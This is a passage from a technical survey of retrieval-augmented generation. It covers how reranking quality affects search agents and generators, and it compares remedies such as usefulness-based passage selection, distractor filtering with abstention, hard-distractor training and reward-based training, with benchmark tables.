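| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |

Of the six agents, the most accurate searched least and the least accurate searched most. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of evidence an agent found in its first 25 searches. Six agents are too few for a reliable estimate, but the pattern also held within single questions, where agents usually answered correctly if they had found a document with the answer and almost never did if they had missed it.

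The study also suggests a limit to how much repeated searching can recover. Agents mostly found their evidence early or not at all, and failed runs continued long after new evidence had stopped appearing. For five of the six agents, 52% to 64% of the errors occurred in runs where the agent never found a document with the answer. Because all six used the same retriever, their recall differed only because of their queries and when they stopped. A stronger ranker could still have helped each of them.

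If evidence arrives early, the first search is a good place to improve ranking. *Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli et al., 2026) replaces only the agent's first search. It breaks the question into clues, searches for each clue separately with BM25, merges the results and reranks them against the full question. The agent then continues with ordinary BM25 searches. With this change, GPT-5.5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 83.1% to 90.5%, cutting its errors by 44%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini also improved. The gain comes from the whole first step, so reranking accounts for only part of it. Still, even a strong 2026 agent evidently does not always recover from a weak first search.

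An agent can find more evidence without giving better answers. *UniCoRn* (2026) tested systems that shorten search results before the agent reads them. On BrowseComp-Plus, adding a reranker improved both the evidence and the answers for most systems. On documents full of numbers, reranking raised recall by up to nearly 20 points, but only two systems gave more accurate answers than an agent that read the full results without reranking. Shortening the results had probably removed figures that the agent needed.

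### Why the benefits look larger than with a single search

Better evidence improves accuracy most when the generator can answer few questions without it. In the earlier formula, delivering the evidence for one more question raises the expected number of correct answers by the use rate minus the fallback rate. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly when given all the evidence and 14.6% when searching with BM25, which implies a very low fallback rate. Many single-search studies use Natural Questions or HotpotQA, where models know more of the answers without retrieval.

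Single-search studies also tend to start with better retrieval. In Irankhah and Arif's test on HotpotQA, BM25 placed at least one gold passage in the top ten for 88% of the questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, a BM25 search using the whole question as the query placed only 1.2% of the evidence in the top five, which leaves far more for a better ranker to find.

Repeated searching adds to the benefit of good ranking because the agent uses the ranker 20 or 30 times for one question, and good early results lead to better queries. Good early results also reduce the number of searches needed, which matters when an agent has a limited budget. In a test by Meng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 74.7% of the evidence but reached the 100-round limit on 354 of the 830 questions. Those questions counted as wrong, and its accuracy was only 45.1%.

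However, an agent does not always gain much from reranking. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, SetR, the best reranker that did not use the reference answers, raised the answer score from 67.1 to 70.5. The agent ran only four or five rounds, and Google had already ranked the results. In the same study, SetR raised F1 from 21.1 to 28.7 on multi-step questions when the system ran a single BM25 search. The two tests used different scoring scales, but a single search can also benefit a lot from reranking when the questions are hard and the first ranking is weak.

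## Ways to stop ranking errors from reaching the answer

An agent can sometimes make up for a bad ranking by searching again. In a system that searches only once, developers have to deal with ranking errors before the generator reads the passages, or make the generator more robust to them. Most remedies require extra time or training, and some introduce new errors.

### Selecting passages by their usefulness

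A ranker that scores only relevance doesn't distinguish harmless irrelevant passages from misleading ones. The usefulness score behind UDCG does, because it scores an irrelevant passage as the negative of its distracting effect. Trappolini and colleagues tested whether choosing passages by this score leads to better answers. They took 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, retrieved 25 passages for each question, and selected five by either relevance or usefulness.

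Both methods put relevant passages first and differ mainly in how they fill the remaining places. Selection by relevance fills them with the irrelevant passages that the retriever ranked highest, while selection by usefulness uses the least distracting ones. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers, and the rest were abstentions.

| Generator | Correct, by relevance | Correct, by usefulness | Wrong, by relevance | Wrong, by usefulness |
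|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.6 | 72.9 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5 | 75.1 | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.4 | 80.2 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.2 | 76.0 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.2 | 76.9 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.1 | 73.5 | 9.4 | 4.8 |

Correct answers rose by less than two points, but wrong answers fell by 40% to 68%. For 13% of the questions, none of the 25 passages was relevant, and a prompt with only weak distractors made it easier for the model to abstain. But as in the UDCG test, any answer given without a relevant passage counted as wrong, so some of the "wrong" answers that were eliminated may have been right.

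These gains are a best case because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the reference answer when it labelled the passages. A live system would have to estimate relevance. If it wrongly labelled a hard distractor as relevant, the passage's score would lose its minus sign and become one of the highest. The generator also has to process each of the 25 candidates separately, and the developer needs access to its token probabilities.

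Selecting passages by grading the answer that the generator produces from each one, as eRAG does, is unreliable. When eRAG selected the passages, only 60.5% to 66.6% of the final answers were correct. It sometimes ranked an irrelevant passage above a relevant one, partly because the answers in this test were graded by word overlap.

### Choosing a set for a particular generator

Scoring each passage separately doesn't show whether two passages repeat each other or which order suits the generator. *Rank4Gen* trains a ranker to choose the passages and their order together for a specified generator. Its training data record which selections led seven generators to better answers.

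There are 1,860,480 ways to pick and order five passages out of 20, too many to test in practice, so the researchers cut the number by a factor of roughly 10,000 before comparing answers. On five benchmarks, the ranker improved most generators' answers, by up to 2.08 F1 points over the best earlier method for choosing sets. This gain is small, given that the ranker may need new training data when the developer changes the generator.

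Jiang and colleagues compared *Rank4Gen* with 11 other rerankers on questions that combine several facts. They graded each set of selected passages as a whole, and across rerankers these grades correlated at 0.92 with answer quality. *Rank4Gen* came second overall with 43.9 out of 100, behind SetR with 45.9. Its passages fitted together well, mainly because they repeated little, but they supported a complete answer slightly less well than SetR's (38.1 against about 40.1).

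Jiang and colleagues also built a selector that gives a language model a list of criteria for each question and asks for a set of documents that meets them. This selector led to the best answers with fewer documents. But the criteria were written with the help of the reference answer, so the result shows what good criteria could achieve rather than what a live system would gain.

### Training with evidence of medium difficulty

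Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, use a selector to find good training material for the generator. Their method, BAR-RAG, looks for sets of passages from which the generator answers correctly about half the time. For each question, the selector proposes eight sets from the top 25 passages, and the generator answers ten times from each. If p is the share of those ten answers that are good enough, the main part of the selector's reward is:

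reward = min(p / c, (1 − p) / (1 − c))

With c set to 0.5, the reward is 1 when half of the ten answers succeed, 0.2 when one or nine do, and 0 when all or none do. Smaller rewards favour relevant passages and sets of about five.

If one passage states the answer outright, the generator can copy it and learns little about combining evidence. If a necessary fact is missing, nearly every attempt fails, so training has few successes to reinforce. Passage sets of medium difficulty produce both successes and failures that can be compared during training.

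This reasoning applies only to training. A passage that makes the answer obvious serves a user best, and BAR-RAG does not use the selector after training. The finished system combines an ordinary retriever with the retrained generator, so it needs no more computation to run than standard RAG. The extra computation comes during training, when each pass generates 80 trial answers per question. The table shows exact-match scores, in per cent, for Qwen 2.5 7B.

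| System | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 39.3 | 26.7 | 28.9 | 4.7 |
| With a reranker | 40.5 | 27.3 | 28.1 | 5.5 |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 42.7 | 32.3 | 32.4 | 6.8 |
| BAR-RAG | 46.9 | 46.9 | 38.8 | 9.1 |

Sun and colleagues report that BAR-RAG outperformed the strongest RAG and reranking systems by an average of 10.3 points across three generators and seven datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because, like BAR-RAG, it retrains the generator. With Qwen 2.5 7B, BAR-RAG outperformed fine-tuning by about 7 points on average.

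The selector accounts for only part of that advantage. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets, the full method scored 44.2%. The score fell to 42.2% without the selector's training and to 36.8% without the generator's training. The largest drop, to 35.6%, came from keeping the questions that the generator always or never answered correctly.

### Rejecting misleading passages before generation

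A system can also check the selected passages before it generates an answer. It can filter out whole passages or compress them by removing sentences or words. If the remaining text is too poor to use, the system can decline to answer.

*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) divides these decisions between two models. A small classifier, the Sieve, first estimates the probability that the passages include misleading text alongside the evidence. If the probability is 0.5 or more, the system abstains. Otherwise, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the Sage, either answers or reports that the evidence is missing.

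Won and colleagues created misleading documents by changing a fact, negating it, or moving it to a different subject. An ordinary reranker would not reliably remove such documents. When the researchers added them to lists of medical search results, a reranker placed those with changed or negated facts in about the top tenth, on average. They trained the Sieve only on documents with a changed fact, but it also recognised the other two kinds.

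The table compares the system with DTA-chatQA, a single language model trained to abstain, on 491 medical questions. The numbers marked "about" are calculated from published rates.

| Outcome | DTA-chatQA | Sieve and Sage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | about 54 | about 46 |
| Wrong answers | 319 | 140 |
| Correct abstentions | 108 | 289 |
| Unnecessary abstentions | about 10 | about 16 |

The two-part system gave about eight fewer correct answers and 179 fewer wrong ones, which is a good trade-off in medicine. It was also up to 1.99 times as fast as DTA-chatQA. The Sieve has about one fifty-fourth as many parameters as the Sage, and the Sage does not run when the Sieve rejects a set.

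The test strongly favours caution, though. About three-quarters of the questions called for abstention, a much higher share than most systems would face. These included 216 cases where the evidence was present alongside a misleading document. The published counts add up only if every answer in those cases was scored as wrong, so a generator that recognised the misleading document and answered correctly would get no credit.

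When the Sieve rejects a question, a system can try removing documents instead of abstaining. Won and colleagues removed each of the top five documents in turn, ran the Sieve again on the other four, and passed a cleaned set to the Sage. For 113 questions that the Sieve had rejected on one dataset, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 86.7%. Passing the same questions to a stronger model or a similar expert gave 71.6%.

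The 24.7% baseline keeps the original abstentions, so the gain doesn't measure how much better filtering is than answering from all five documents. Removing one document at a time also leaves a misleading document in any set that contains two. All the misleading documents were artificial, and the Sieve needed labelled examples from each specialist field, though fewer than 200.

### When a filter removes the evidence

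A filter can mistakenly drop a needed passage, just as a ranker can. Levy and colleagues found that answers were most faithful to the passages when they switched off two automatic checks, one for hallucination and one for answer quality. When an answer failed a check, the system refined its evidence and tried again, which could remove the passages that supported the answer. For one question that needed several facts, this refinement removed 14 of 15 chunks.

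Lee and colleagues saw a similar problem in three methods that rewrite or reorganise the context. These methods removed only some of the distracting text, sometimes removed information the task needed, and did not noticeably improve robustness. They depend on language models, which the distracting text can also mislead.

Systems that do more processing can still be worth the extra computation. Levy and colleagues compared four complete designs on a mixture of three question sets. Two of the designs, Balanced and Max-reliable, verify their answers in up to three rounds, and Balanced also compresses the passages.

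| Design | nDCG at 10 | Faithfulness | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.7 s |
| Standard | 0.860 | 0.739 | 5.3 s |
| Balanced | 0.840 | 0.911 | 12.3 s |
| Max-reliable | 0.804 | 0.916 | 14.2 s |

Balanced was much more faithful than Standard, but took more than twice as long. Each design used its own answer prompt, which may explain part of the difference. Max-reliable was barely more faithful than Balanced, and its ranking was worse.

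The best design for ranking also depended on the collection's size. As the collection grew from about 5,000 documents to 200,000, the rankings of Speed and Standard steadily worsened, while those of the two heavier designs hardly changed. Standard had the best rankings up to 15,000 documents, and Balanced had the best from 25,000. At 200,000, Balanced's nDCG was 13.7% higher.

Faithfulness did not fall in the same way. For the three slower designs, it peaked at about 50,000 documents, dipped at 100,000 and then recovered. Levy and colleagues suggest that a larger collection has more documents with overlapping information, so other documents can still support the answer when the ranker misses the original source. These comparisons used at most 200 questions each, so small differences mean little. But a developer who tests filters on a few thousand documents could easily choose the wrong design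 for a large collection.

The benefit of extra filters and checks also depends on the generator. In the same study, a stronger generator helped the lightest design far more than the heaviest one, so a developer with a strong model may gain less from adding them.

### Training on hard distractors

Developers can also train the generator to cope with poorly chosen passages. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. One training set used ordinary search results and another used reranked ones. In the third, half the prompts had one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages the researchers could find or generate, and the other half had only distractors.

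The table shows accuracy on other Natural Questions items for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent.

| Passages used in training | Evidence in the prompt | Evidence missing | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 | 12.8 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary search results | 62.4 | 21.0 | 46.9 |
| Reranked results | 63.2 | 19.9 | 47.0 |
| Hard distractors | 59.8 | 32.0 | 49.4 |

Training on hard distractors raised overall accuracy by 2.5 points compared with training on ordinary results. Accuracy rose 11 points when the evidence was missing but fell 2.6 points when it was present. At these rates, this training improves overall accuracy only if the evidence is missing for more than about 19% of questions. In this test, it was missing for about 37%. The same training could make a system with a good retriever and reranker less accurate, because the evidence would be missing less often.

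The benefits extended to other datasets, though on PopQA training on reranked results was slightly better. On TriviaQA, the same model scored 82.0% after training on hard distractors and 78.7% after training on ordinary results, and on WebQuestions it scored 51.0% and 48.0%. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B gained more, especially on WebQuestions, where it scored 49.7% compared with 42.1%. A third of the test prompts used the same kinds of hard distractor as training, which may favour this method, but the improvement on questions without evidence also appeared with ordinary prompts.

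In half of the training prompts, the model had to give the reference answer although none of the passages contained it. This teaches it to ignore the passages and answer from parametric knowledge, which helps with public facts it already knows but is the opposite of what a company needs when only its own documents contain the answer. After the training, the model still failed to give the right answer to 68% of the questions whose passages lacked it. Won and colleagues trained the Sage to abstain from such questions, so a developer has to decide which behaviour is safer before choosing the training data.

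### Rewarding the model for finding the evidence

Lee and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning on data with added distractors, but it usually made their models worse. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns to reproduce new examples. Amiraz and colleagues trained ordinary chat models for a narrow question-answering task, whereas Lee and colleagues trained models that reason at length and tested them on many kinds of task, so the training had more abilities to disrupt. That difference could explain the conflicting results, though neither study tests it.

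Reinforcement learning worked better. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This changes the model's reasoning less than training it to copy someone else's text. The simplest version rewards only a correct final answer, which a model can reach from parametric knowledge or by luck, without learning to separate evidence from distractors.

A rationale-aware reward, called RARE, trains a model to pick out helpful information while it reasons. The model copies or paraphrases this information into a marked section. A second language model compares the section with the known evidence and gives an extra reward if they match. During training, the share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell steadily.

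The next table shows the ordinary mean of NoisyBench's three RAG tests with hard negatives, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.5 | 18.4 | 48.3 |
| Special prompt | 27.7 | 17.1 | 52.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.4 | 16.5 | 30.4 |
| Reward for the answer | 27.4 | 36.1 | 51.4 |
| Reward for the answer and the evidence | 29.7 | 32.7 | 53.2 |

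Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score of every model, by almost 18 points for the largest. The combined reward worked best for both Qwen models, but for the DeepSeek model, rewarding only the answer worked better on all three tests. For the largest model, a prompt that guided it through the supplied documents did almost as well as the combined reward without any training, so the paper's conclusion that prompting fails is too broad for RAG.

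The size of the overall benefit is also uncertain. The paper reports that the combined reward raised Qwen3-4B's average with random documents by 55%, but the 11 scores it lists give an increase of only 25%. The method also needs training examples with known evidence and a second model to judge the quoted text.

### Adding irrelevant documents to pretraining

According to the report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, training had taught the model to rely on documents that did not contain the answer. To teach it to use long prompts, the developers at Yandex had added synthetic questions whose answers were always in the supplied documents. This did improve scores on standard long-context tests.

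Training on questions accompanied by irrelevant text reduced the relative loss in accuracy from such documents from 30–40% to 10%. If a model answers 68% of questions correctly without documents, it would lose about 20 to 27 percentage points before this training and 7 after it.

Only the developer of a base model can make this change during pretraining, but the same mistake is easy to make in fine-tuning. If a company trains its generator only on questions with the right document attached, the training data contains no examples of failed searches. The AliceAI figures measure only how well the model handles unhelpful documents, not whether it became less likely to use helpful ones, which is the loss that Amiraz and colleagues measured.

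### Drafting an answer before reading the passages

Some remedies need only a different prompt. Cao and colleagues tested two, each of which adds a step before the final answer. In OwnKnow, the model first answers without any passages, and the system adds this draft to the prompt with the search results. In S2A, the model first identifies the relevant passages and then answers from those alone.

OwnKnow consistently made the models more robust by the three measures described earlier, probably because the draft gave them a fixed starting point. But it also seemed to lower their best accuracy with retrieval. A draft protects a correct answer, but it can also make the model keep a wrong one that the passages should have corrected.

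Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions. With an ordinary prompt, the passages correct 30 of its wrong answers and make five right ones wrong. With a draft, they correct 25 and make two right ones wrong.

| Invented result | Ordinary prompt | With a draft answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers spoiled | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 30 | 25 |
| No-degradation rate | 95% | 98% |
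| Accuracy | 75% | 73% |

The draft makes the system safer by one measure but less accurate by the other. Using a draft makes most sense for stable, well-known facts, since on recent events it may be the outdated answer that retrieval was meant to replace.

S2A did not improve robustness, although similar filtering had helped in earlier tests with artificial noise. Cao and colleagues suspect that passages from a real retriever are harder to tell apart from evidence than artificial noise is. S2A also relies on the model to reject the same passages that would mislead it. Won and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate classifier, but they tested it with artificial noise, so it is unclear how much of its advantage would remain with real search results.

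### Which remedy fits which error

The right remedy depends on what the ranker did wrong and on whether the evidence is still in the prompt.

| Ranking error | Suitable remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A needed passage is missing | Abstain, or search again | Abstaining when the model knew the answer |
| A related passage misleads the generator | Select by usefulness, or train with a reward for finding evidence | A hard distractor labelled as relevant gets a high score |
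| A false passage contradicts the evidence | Detect the conflict and remove the passage | Removing the true passage instead |
| All the passages are unhelpful, but the model knows the answer | Train on hard distractors, or draft an answer first | Unsupported or outdated answers |
| The passages are in a harmful order | Choose the set and its order for that generator | New training for each generator |

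If the retrieved documents lack the needed fact, no filter or prompt can supply it. Won and colleagues therefore suggest searching again when the Sage detects missing evidence, and removing the misleading document when the Sieve flags one. A system that abstains without recording why cannot choose between these two remedies.
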